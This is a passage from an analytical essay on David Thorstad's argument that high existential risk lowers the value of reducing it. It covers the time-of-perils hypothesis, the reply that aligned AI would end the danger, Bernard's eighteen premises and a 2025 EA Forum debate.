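Those are good reasons to reject endless exponential growth, but a limited period of growth can also make reducing risk much more valuable. Suppose that every century after this one is worth 1,000*v*. At a constant risk of 20%, cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth about 80*v*, more than under cubic growth. If later centuries are each worth a million times as much as this one, the same cut is worth about 80,000*v*. Thorstad's low figures for pessimists therefore depend on both the risk staying high and value growing slowly over the next few centuries.

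### Cutting the risk in every century

The projects considered so far affect only this century, but someone might found an institution that reduces risk for several centuries. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* times *v*, so an institution that did this for 300 years would be worth 3*v*, the value of three centuries.

Thorstad then supposes that one act today could cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century. Its value would be

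*f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, a 10% cut in every century's risk is worth five ninths of *v*, because lowering the risk to 18% raises the value of the whole future from 4*v* to about 4.56*v*. A 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and raises the future's value to 49*v*, a gain of 45*v*. Cutting risk that much in every century would be an enormous achievement for an act in a single century, but it would add only the value of 45 centuries.

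The value in the formula grows without limit as *f* approaches 100%, and ending all existential risk for ever would have infinite value. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this. Some pessimists might claim that survival has infinite value for another reason. Thorstad warns that giving weight to very small chances of infinite value invites the charge of fanaticism, and he doubts that people can create infinite value, because they can only ever reach a finite amount of space.

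### The time of perils

In all these models, the danger never passes. But Thorstad defines existential risk pessimism as a claim about this century only, and many pessimists expect later centuries to be safer. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some learn to limit these technologies and survive what he called the time of perils, and others die. Thorstad uses Sagan's phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

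Let *N* be the number of dangerous centuries, each with a risk *r*, and let *r*<sub>*l*</sub> be the lower risk in every century afterwards. The safe period, once humanity reaches it, is worth

*V*<sub>safe</sub> = *v*(1 − *r*<sub>*l*</sub>)/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>

A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>

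The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed *v*. Any astronomical value must therefore come from the second term, which covers the safe centuries. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, but humanity must also survive the other *N* − 1 dangerous centuries to reach *V*<sub>safe</sub>. The table gives the value of a 10% cut this century when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

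| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad writes that with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the reduction in risk is worth 160 centuries. But his table and formula give 16 centuries at 0.1% and 160 at 0.01%. The 2022 paper contains the same error. The error makes the pessimist's position look ten times better than it is, so correcting it helps Thorstad's case slightly.

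The cut is worth a lot only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, each tenfold drop in the later risk makes the cut about ten times as valuable, so a later risk of one in 100 million per century would make it worth 1.6 million centuries. If it lasts 50 centuries, the chance of surviving them all is about one in 70,000, so a safer future afterwards adds little to the cut's value.

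Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend and will probably live a long and happy life after that. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on getting through the weekend. If the 20% daily risk lasts for a year, the chance of survival is about 1 in 10<sup>35</sup>, and it makes more sense to enjoy whatever time is left.

If the dangerous period is short, a higher risk can also make the cut more valuable. The second term of the formula is largest when *r* = 1/*N*, so if the danger lasts two centuries, the value of a 10% cut rises with the risk until the risk reaches about 50% per century. If the danger lasts five centuries, the value rises until the risk reaches about 20%. People who expect a brief period of danger can therefore keep the ordinary view that larger risks deserve more effort, and Thorstad's conclusion applies to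 them only if their risk estimates are extremely high.

### Reasons to expect a safer future

Pessimists can't assume that the danger will pass. They think the risk is high because people have built technologies with unprecedented destructive power, and the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise, since future technologies will probably be more powerful. Thorstad examines three arguments that the risk will fall, and finds none of them strong enough. He leaves aside a fourth, that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, because he thinks it raises too many difficult questions for one paper.

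Sagan and Ord blame the danger on humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and think people will be safer when wisdom catches up. Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect people to become less prejudiced and more used to thinking about global risks this century. Thorstad accepts that such trends might help, but argues that they are much too modest to reduce a risk from 20% to 0.01%, a 2,000-fold drop.

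Ord has a more ambitious version, in which humanity as a whole acquires virtues that its individual members may lack. Thorstad tests two of these virtues. One is unity, which would make governments act for everyone instead of only their own citizens. A state with 5% of the world's people would then be concerned for 20 times as many, so he concludes that unity could make reducing the risk at most 20 times more important to it. He wrongly says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's people, when only India and China do. The United States has about 4%, so the figure is still roughly right for the largest powers. But his limit covers only how much more a united world would care about the risk, and leaves out that countries that stopped competing would also have less reason to build dangerous technologies.

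The other virtue is patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations or held citizens' assemblies to represent them, and Thorstad agrees that such reforms have made governments more patient, for instance about climate change. But the pessimist needs a far stronger effect, in which largely impatient people come to accept great sacrifices for the distant future. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were. Thorstad allows that some other virtue, or several together, might be enough, but he has not seen a detailed argument for this.

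The second argument comes from economics. As countries grow rich, they often pollute more at first and less later, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk could follow the same pattern. In his model, some workers produce consumption goods and the rest produce safety. Consumption *C* and safety *H* depend on the technology in each sector (*A* and *B*) and the number of workers (*L*<sub>*C*</sub> and *L*<sub>*H*</sub>):

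*C* = *A*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sub>*C*</sub> and *H* = *B*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sub>*H*</sub>

The risk is proportional to *C*<sup>ε</sup>*H*<sup>−β</sup>, so it rises with consumption, *C*, and falls with safety, *H*. If ε and β are both 1, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, but moving from 1% of workers in safety to 10% cuts it to one eleventh. Richer people have more reason to shift workers into safety, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Aschenbrenner proved that, under certain conditions, a society that allocates its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero fast enough to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

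In 2022 Thorstad called this probably the best argument for the time of perils. His main objection is that the risk formula uses consumption, while pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered diseases, which are dangers that grow with technology. If technology replaced consumption in the formula, the proofs would no longer hold, because technology is an input to both sectors and Aschenbrenner's results are about outputs.

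Safety technology can also be dangerous. More workers can't stop a large asteroid without deflection technology, and Ord himself thinks developing it would be a mistake, because a state or company could use it to push an asteroid towards the Earth. Finally, Aschenbrenner's result assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country gains from safety that others pay for, and politicians think about the next election. This objection is especially hard for pessimists to answer, because they have long complained that the world spends far too little on existential risk.

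The third argument is that humanity will be safer once it has settled other planets. Milan Ćirković, another astronomer, thinks this is the only way to survive in the long term, and Elon Musk has given it as a main reason for going to Mars. A second planet would be excellent protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord estimates that all natural risks amount to one in 10,000 over the next century, so removing them would lower his total from 16.67% to about 16.66%. Settlement might also help with the risk from climate change, which he puts at one in a thousand.

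Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from threats such as AI and bioterrorism. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could defeat a machine that had taken control of the Earth, or that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a disease would be unable to send it to a nearby planet. Settlements many light years apart would be better protected, because people in one system might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began in another. But building them would take many thousands of years, and at a risk of 20% per century humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving two thousand years.

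### What the argument leaves standing

Thorstad still thinks some projects to reduce existential risk may be so cost-effective that their benefits to people alive today justify them, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than everything else. He also thinks his argument helps consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and are often criticized for demanding too much. If survival is worth less, their view is less likely to require people to neglect today's poor for the sake of the distant future.

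In an earlier example, a research programme lowered a baseline risk of 20% to 19.99%, and one researcher contributed a hundredth of the effect. Assuming ten billion lives per century, on the Simple Model the programme is worth 0.0005*v*, or five million lives, and the researcher's share is worth 50,000. The programme's figures were invented, and with a smaller effect the researcher might do more good elsewhere. But if they were roughly right, the case for the work would still be very strong even at a constant risk of 20%. Thorstad's own example is a relative cut of one trillionth, which on the same assumption is worth a hundredth of a life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be better.

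In debates about p(doom), people who want more spending on AI safety usually argue that the risk is high, and their critics argue that it is low. If high risk lowers the value of reducing it, then, as Thorstad put it in *Guest Post*, a short version of the argument for general readers, many of them may have been arguing for their opponents.

In a footnote to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds the qualification that low risks may be harder to reduce. If a dollar removes a larger share of a high risk than of a low one, perhaps because nobody has yet taken the cheapest precautions, pessimists have more reason to spend it even under the Simple Model. The formulas don't show how much risk reduction a dollar buys.

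### Cumulative risk and population

The same paper criticises the figures other philosophers use in these calculations. Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction saves 100 million expected lives only if it applies to cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at some point in the next billion years. To have even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving that long, humanity would need a risk of less than about two in a million per century. That is around 100,000 times lower than pessimists think the risk is now, so on their view even this small cut in cumulative risk would require a huge cut in the risk per century.

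It is also mostly out of reach for people alive today. If this generation runs a 10% risk, about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million, and nobody now living can ensure that. This criticism also depends on the time of perils hypothesis being false. If later centuries would be safe anyway, a 10<sup>−8</sup> cut in this century's risk would save nearly as many lives as Bostrom calculated. Thorstad mostly leaves that hypothesis aside in this paper.

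A related mistake is to assess one danger as if there were no others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable of their three models, saving a year of life costs between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad added a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, because people who escape a pandemic may still die in another catastrophe. When he also assumed that the programme would affect only this century, the cost rose to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. By the same reasoning, an AI safety project is worth less if engineered diseases are likely to kill everyone anyway.

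Thorstad's third criticism concerns population and doesn't depend on the risk being high. Bostrom and others estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographers try to predict how many there will be. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the two or so needed to keep a population stable. Demographers expect the world's population to peak at no more than 11 or 12 billion by 2100 and then decline.

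The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if births settled at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. That is two or three groups of ten billion people. MacAskill described a future in which ten billion people at a time live on Earth for 500 million years, which would make five million such groups.

Some critics of demographers expect families with many children to become a larger share of the population, or new technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and that washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours didn't stop the decline. But a projection that holds birth rates constant for many centuries is not very reliable, and he invites readers to apply their own uncertainty to it. Someone who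 gives MacAskill's future even a 1% chance should expect about 50,000 groups of ten billion people, before allowing for extinction. A person must therefore be nearly certain of the low projection for it to reduce that expected number much.

Thorstad also tries a very optimistic assumption from a model by Tarsney, that humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, starting in a thousand years. Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. Preventing extinction did more good as long as the later risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes only the speed of expansion, supposing settlers need a thousand years to fill one planet before they move to the next star, about five light years away. The later risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century.

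These population figures leave out digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. Digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. Thorstad notes that anyone who counts such minds may want to protect them even at the expense of future humans, and he lets readers draw their own conclusions.

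## The reply that AI would end the period of high risk, 2022 to 2026

Thorstad's low figures depend on the danger lasting for many centuries, but many people who worry about AI expect it to last for less than one. They think the largest risk today comes from future AI systems with goals that people don't share. But developers might build a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that is aligned, meaning that its goals fit what people want. Such a system could protect humanity from engineered diseases, nuclear war and any misaligned AI that came later. The time of perils would then end soon after superintelligence arrived, because it would have either destroyed humanity or made it safe.

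In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions a version of this argument in which AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets the argument aside. That is fair in a single paper, but it leaves a large gap. Ord puts the risk from AI this century at about 10%, and the risks from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen technologies at about 3% each. For anyone with similar estimates, getting safely through the arrival of AI would remove most of the danger, even if it had no other benefit.

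### One dangerous century

Thorstad's own model shows how much depends on this. His table starts at two dangerous centuries, but his formula also covers one, and then it becomes very simple. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>

where *r* is the risk this century, *r*<sub>*l*</sub> the risk in each later century and *v* the value of a century. The last factor, *v*/*r*<sub>*l*</sub>, is the value of surviving. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, survival is worth 1,000*v*. A 10% cut is then worth 20*v* when this century's risk is 20%, and only 2*v* when it is 2%. In the Simple Model, where the danger never ends, both cuts are worth 0.1*v*.

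When the danger lasts *N* centuries, the part of the value that comes from the safe centuries is proportional to

*r*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup>

The slope of this expression is (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 2</sup>(1 − *Nr*), so the value peaks at *r* = 1/*N*. Beyond that point, the extra danger removed no longer makes up for the lower chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. If only one century is dangerous, there are no others to survive, so the value keeps rising until the risk reaches 100%. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the later risk is 0.1%.

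| Dangerous centuries | Risk of 2% per century | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 50*v* |
| 2 | 2*v* | 16*v* | 25*v* |
| 5 | 1.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 3.2*v* |
| 10 | 1.7*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.2*v* |
| 50 | 0.8*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

How long the danger lasts matters most to the people with the highest estimates of p(doom). For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the value of reducing it changes by a factor of about 250 depending on whether the danger lasts one century or ten, while for someone who puts it at 2%, the difference hardly matters.

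The comparison looks different for cuts of a fixed number of percentage points. If the danger lasts one century, a cut of one percentage point is worth 10*v* whatever the initial risk. If it lasts two centuries, the same cut is worth 9.8*v* at a risk of 2% and 8*v* at 20%. If it lasts five, the values are 9.3*v* and 4.1*v*. A higher risk never makes the cut more valuable, but when the danger is short it reduces its value only a little. In the Simple Model, by contrast, the cut is worth a tenth as much at a risk of 20% as at 2%.

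Thorstad would accept all of this arithmetic, but he questions whether anyone has good reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety.

### A danger faced once

Writers on existential risk distinguish a transition risk, which is faced once, from a state risk, which continues for as long as a condition lasts. An operation that carries a 20% chance of death and otherwise cures the disease is a transition risk, while a chronic illness that carries a 20% chance of death every year is a state risk. Both patients face the same risk this year, but only the one having the operation can expect to grow old. Nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger continues for as long as the weapons exist. The reply that AI would end the period of high risk treats the arrival of superintelligence as a transition risk.

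*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay that criticises Thorstad's papers, uses this distinction to question constant rates of risk. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which the essay calls plausible if depressing. The chance of surviving 10,000 years would be less than one in 22,000, which the essay calls much too low. A constant rate implies that people face the same gamble every year, but with superintelligence there may be only one gamble. If it is impossible to build, it will never kill anyone, and if people build it and survive, the danger may be over.

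A transition risk can look permanent when nobody knows when the transition will happen. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 50% risk of extinction, that people build it only once, and that in any century that begins without it there is a 20% chance that they will. The risk of extinction is then 10% this century and 10% in every later century that begins without superintelligence. Humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, but someone who took the 10% rate to be permanent would conclude that it is almost certain to die out.

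Unlike an operation, a new technology can remain dangerous after people survive its introduction. Nuclear weapons have been a danger ever since they were invented. AI could also remain dangerous, with each new generation of systems bringing another chance of misalignment and more people able to build one. The essay concedes that some risk may persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors, an arrangement known as a singleton. So the transition ends the danger only if something stops people from building dangerous systems afterwards, which depends on politics as well as engineering.

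### A fair chance of lasting safety

Defenders don't need to show that AI will probably bring lasting safety. The most influential statement of this point is Carl Shulman's forum comment, *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* (2022), which replied to a post that discounted the future for the risk of extinction. Shulman, who has worked on existential risk for many years, thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives.

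Shulman gives several reasons, only some of which involve AI. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap and widespread detection, physical barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed, and places able to make most things locally could recover from a collapse in trade. Settling space would protect against local disasters. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and the same AI police systems might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable arrangement, and then to stay there.

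Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a state at more than 50%, but his argument works with a much lower chance. If a safe civilisation would last a million centuries on average, a 50% chance of reaching safety still gives an expected future of about half a million centuries. To bring the expected future down to a few centuries, a critic has to be almost certain that humanity will never reach lasting safety, and Shulman finds such confidence quite implausible.

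The same point applies to discount rates, as the climate economist Martin Weitzman showed in a paper that Shulman cites. Over long periods, the lowest plausible rate determines nearly all of the result. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk stays at 20% per century for ever and an even chance that it falls at once to one in a million. Humanity would almost certainly survive 100 centuries in the second case and almost certainly not in the first, so its overall chance is about one in two. Averaging the two rates first would give about 10% per century and wrongly put the chance of survival at one in 38,000.

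Suppose that this century's risk is cut by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and that the risk in each later century is 0.1% if the danger ends and 20% if it doesn't. The cut is worth 20*v* if the danger is certain to end after this century, 10*v* if the probability of that is 50%, about 2*v* at 10% and 0.3*v* at 1%. If the later risk would fall to one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the cut is worth about 200*v* even at a probability of 1%. Reducing risk now can therefore be very valuable even if lasting safety is unlikely, provided that the safety would be nearly perfect.

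*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed clearly too low. Many people would agree, but the argument depends heavily on this number, and a subjective judgement is weak support for it.

Multiplying these probabilities can also mislead, because a cut in risk has lasting value only if the danger is high now and low later in the same possible future. Suppose two views are equally likely. On the pessimistic view, people can't control dangerous technology, and the risk is 39% in every century. On the optimistic view, the risk is 1% this century and 0.1% in each later century. The average risk this century is 20%, and there is a 50% chance of lasting safety. Multiplying these averages values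 cutting this century's risk by a tenth at about 10*v*, but the correct figure is 0.55*v*. It is lower because a later catastrophe would probably follow anyway on the pessimistic view, and there is little risk to cut on the optimistic one.

Someone who has a high p(doom) because they doubt humanity's competence in general, but expect a safe future because they trust technology, may be combining two views that can't both be right. Treating AI as a transition avoids this problem, because a single view then predicts both the high risk and the safety that follows.

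### Whether the rescue needs a singularity

Since writing that footnote, Thorstad has mostly answered the AI reply by attacking an idea on which he thinks it depends. The singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will learn to improve themselves, that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster, and that they will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human intelligence, and disputes only the growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence needs seven and a half months to double. It passes a thousand times its starting level about three days before the 18-month mark, when it becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks that claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt:

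- **Good ideas become harder to find.** American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The research effort needed to keep doubling the capacity of computer chips rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If AI could speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and leave the last tenth unchanged, the whole process would become only ten times faster. Power plants and factories take time to build.
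- **Physical limits apply.** Chips overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Performance grows more slowly than computing power.** The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains.

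These are good reasons to doubt that a burst of growth would continue forever. They are weaker evidence about how far it would go before it stopped, and the reply that AI would end the period of high risk depends on how far it would go. Thorstad was also writing in 2022, when AI systems did very little AI research, so his examples concern research by people.

The connection to existential risk became explicit in October 2025, when Haimes interviewed Thorstad for the podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Thorstad said that people often tell him they can worry about AI without believing in a singularity. When he asks them why the risk should fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for a billion years, they answer that AI will quickly become so capable that it will deal with every other danger. He replied that anyone who credits AI with such powers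 has to explain where they come from, and that the most popular version of the argument attributes them to a singularity.

This problem affects only some defenders. People who fear AI because they expect an intelligence explosion can consistently expect an aligned system to be just as powerful. People who follow Carlsmith, whose argument doesn't require superintelligence, need a separate argument that AI strong enough to be dangerous would also be strong enough to make the world safe. Disempowering humanity might take much less ability than protecting it from every threat for millions of years.

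The period of high risk may also end without AI, though more slowly. Most of the protections on Shulman's list require a rich and technically advanced society, and it could take 200 or 300 years to build them. In Thorstad's model, if the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth 12.8*v*. That is not much less than the 20*v* it is worth if the danger lasts only one century. But people would also have those 300 years to invent new weapons.

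### Eighteen premises

The fullest examination of the AI reply comes from someone who was not trying to refute it. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists what would have to be true for AI to end the time of perils and for this to make the reduction of existential risk overwhelmingly important. He finds 18 premises, in four groups:

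| Claim | Premises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 6 | Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI |
| Aligned AI would make the risk very low | 5 | Aligned AI stays aligned indefinitely |
| The future would be long, large and good | 5 | The lives of animals will not be too bad |
| Morality gives that future enormous weight | 2 | Value adds up across lives |

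The second group contains the reply to Thorstad. An aligned AI would have to solve the other existential risks, including great-power war, which may be harder to prevent than a natural disaster. It would also have to stop anyone from deploying a misaligned rival, keep its goals through every later version, and resist people trying to corrupt it. If it did what its developers wanted, the plan would work only if bad actors could never gain control of it. There would also have to be no danger that even the AI fails to foresee.

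Some of these conditions have political drawbacks. If making a deadly disease remains easier than stopping one, an AI could keep people safe only by preventing them from making one, and that might take more surveillance than they would accept. Bernard asks what freedoms people would have to give up, and at what point the added safety would no longer justify the loss. The question is awkward for defenders because a permanent loss of human control is one of the catastrophes they want to prevent. An AI police force that nobody could remove for a billion years might be safe or disastrous, depending on who had set its rules.

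Bernard gives no probabilities for the premises, but he thinks a low credence in the whole story is reasonable. A footnote shows how quickly the credence can fall if all 18 premises are necessary and independent. If each has a 75% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 0.56% chance. At 50% each, the chance is 0.00038%, or about one in 260,000. At 25% each, it is about one in 70 billion, though the footnote gives a figure 100 times too high.

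Bernard rightly warns in the footnote against taking the exercise literally. The premises are not independent, since an AI able to prevent a world war could probably also stop a misaligned rival. Anyone who accepts the first premise should therefore give the second a higher probability. Bernard also says that some premises may not be necessary, and he leaves out routes to safety that don't involve AI. Including those routes could only raise the total probability.

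The list is also longer than a reply to Thorstad requires. The pessimist he addresses already accepts that risk is high now, and Thorstad's model counts every future life in full and assumes that future centuries are good. The reply therefore needs only the five premises about what aligned AI would do. Even if these are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3% if each has a 50% chance, and about 24% if each has a 75% chance. Those figures are close to the 5% or 10% that the essay proposed on instinct, and high enough for Shulman's argument to work.

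The full list matters for the stronger conclusion that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than other work. According to Rethink Priorities, people who base that conclusion on this story alone have to let their decisions depend on probabilities below 1% and may need a fanatical decision theory.

A probability of 0.56% is not tiny by the standards of that debate, since hardly anyone proposes to ignore a chance of one in 200. But the calculation includes another small number. If a researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and a 0.56% credence that survival would lead to the long and valuable future, their chance of securing that future is about one in 180 million. A high p(doom) does not raise that credence, so even someone who is sure that the danger is real may be relying on a very small chance.

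### What the safe centuries would contain

The value of lasting safety depends on how much value later centuries have. Bernard's third group of premises concerns this value, and several of them could be false even in a perfectly safe world. An AI that answers to a broad public might prevent extinction but not settle space or create digital minds, because people agree only on the first goal. The human population might keep shrinking. Factory farming might spread with humanity, or people might treat conscious machines as slaves.

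In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) use standard models of population to argue that preventing extinction is not uniquely cost-effective for someone who gives future people equal weight, because other work can also have lasting benefits and be at least as cost-effective. The AI reply therefore doesn't single out preventing extinction. If AI made the future long and safe, it would also raise the value of anything else whose effects last.

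William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They reject the assumption that nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If good futures vary widely in value, improving the future that follows survival may do as much for the long term as making survival more likely. Improving that future is more urgent if society settles into the stable arrangement Shulman expects, because a mediocre arrangement could last as long as a good one.

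### The forum thread of May 2025

Three years after Thorstad's first paper, the standard answer to him was still hard to identify. Mathers (2025) asked about it on the EA Forum in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Mathers wanted something more official than forum comments, and pointed out that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, had shifted almost entirely to AI risk partly because of arguments about the long-term future.

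The most popular answer came from Philip Trammell, an economist who knows Thorstad well. Trammell wrote that, as far as he could see, others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject before Thorstad made it. Readers who knew the earlier work saw nothing new and moved on, while newcomers assumed nobody had an answer.

His worked example, however, is about another of Thorstad's papers, not the high-risk argument. In that paper, Thorstad argues that we should make relatively few of our choices based on their long-term effects. Trammell replied that donors can always give to asteroid monitoring, which Greaves and MacAskill had already argued does more good in the long run than the best global health charity does in the short run. Others in the thread objected that most people who care about the long term give to AI safety instead. One added that if AI is likely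 to cause a catastrophe within decades, asteroid monitoring has much less future to protect. This objection repeats Thorstad's high-risk argument, which the asteroid example doesn't answer. Trammell also mentioned that he had emailed Thorstad an objection to the time of perils paper, but he didn't say what it was.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered more directly by linking to Shulman's comment. He gave a similar reply to Thorstad's argument that the population will be small. He argued that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no clear group opposes them. He also expects larger families to push birth rates back up eventually, as some critics of demographers do. He therefore thinks a very large future population is not vanishingly unlikely, and that a fair chance of one is enough for his argument.

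Vasco Grilo, another commenter, doubted an assumption that both sides usually make, that lowering risk in the near term raises the chance of reaching lasting safety. He knew of no model showing how it would do so. He wrote that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. The objection is strong against measures that only buy time, since they help in the long run only if somebody uses the time well. It is weaker against work that makes the first superintelligence more likely to be aligned, if that system would end the danger.

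A different commenter asked why people who are very pessimistic about aligning AI don't give up and donate to malaria charities, as Thorstad's argument seems to imply they should. In the model with one dangerous century, they can still have good reason to work on the risk. If humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving the arrival of AI, but the risk afterwards is 0.1% per century, a 10% cut in the risk from AI would raise the chance of survival to 19% and be worth 90*v*. Pessimism is a reason to give up only if it extends to the centuries after AI, or if nothing anyone does will reduce the risk.

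Trammell later offered an explanation for why no one had published a reply. By the time Thorstad's arguments were well known enough to need one, most of the few people who had worked on the case for the long term had moved to other projects, mainly because AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

The thread also includes a quotation from an earlier podcast in which Thorstad replies to the kind of answer Greenblatt gave. He calls his strategy "shedding zeros". His opponents begin with a case that looks 10 or 15 orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Whenever he raises an objection, they say they might lose eight or nine orders of magnitude and still win. Mathers had asked about two such objections, and Thorstad's point is that a defender's case may survive each objection separately but not all of them together. He is now writing a book that combines the objections.

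Defenders do have to add up the reductions in expected value, but the total may be much smaller than eight or nine orders of magnitude. A 50% chance of lasting safety halves the expected value, a 5% chance reduces it by a little over one order of magnitude, and 18 independent premises at 50% each reduce it by between five and six. The reductions can also overlap. If aligned AI makes the world safe, it may well make large numbers of digital minds possible too, so a defender who has already discounted for uncertainty about safety shouldn't discount for uncertainty about digital minds as though the two were unrelated.

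## What the catalogs and FAQs say, 2016 to 2026

Greenblatt answered Thorstad by linking to a 2022 forum comment, which newcomers to AI risk are unlikely to find on their own. They are more likely to read a catalog of objections and replies, and people were compiling those long before Thorstad made his argument. Kaj Sotala answered 14 objections in 2007. In October 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk with many arguments against worrying about superintelligence, and MIRI published a reply less than three months later.

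Graves, who wrote MIRI's reply, included a short argument for starting work early, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote with approval in *AI Risk Skepticism*. If the dangers of AI are easy to avert, people lose very little by starting early. If they are hard to avert "(but doable)", people lose a lot by starting late. The argument is sensible and needs no estimate of p(doom). But the words in brackets leave out the case that worries many critics, in which nothing anyone does now would help. In that case, people who start early lose whatever the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

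*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021) reproduces parts of a list that the computer scientist Stuart Russell (not the philosopher who wrote on fanaticism) drew up for a 2019 book. Russell sorted people's first reactions to AI risk into denial, deflection and instant solutions. Deflection means accepting that the problem is real but arguing against trying to solve it, for instance because it is unsolvable or because other things matter more. Critics who raise Pascal's mugging or Thorstad's argument would probably fall into this group. Russell describes the group's other priorities, with some sarcasm, as more important than "the end of civilization". He is comparing the sizes of two problems, but a donor has to compare what a donation would do about each.

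Russell also collected remarks that he expected AI researchers to regret. One was that there is no reason to worry about superintelligent AI, since nobody worries about black holes appearing near the Earth, which would end the species but are highly unlikely. Russell answered each remark, but Yampolskiy left the answers out because he thought the remarks too weak to need them. The black hole remark deserved an answer because it raises the question of how unlikely a disaster has to be before people may ignore it.

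Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Russell's reply to a similar remark, that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell pointed out that people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, whereas nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. His reply is a good reason to think the danger is more likely than the comparison suggests, but it concerns only the baseline risk.

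### How to judge a reply

People who compile a catalog can treat an objection in several ways. They can:

- leave it out;
- reply that the probability of catastrophe is not small;
- address the chance of making a difference;
- defend a decision rule, or explain why survival would be worth a lot;
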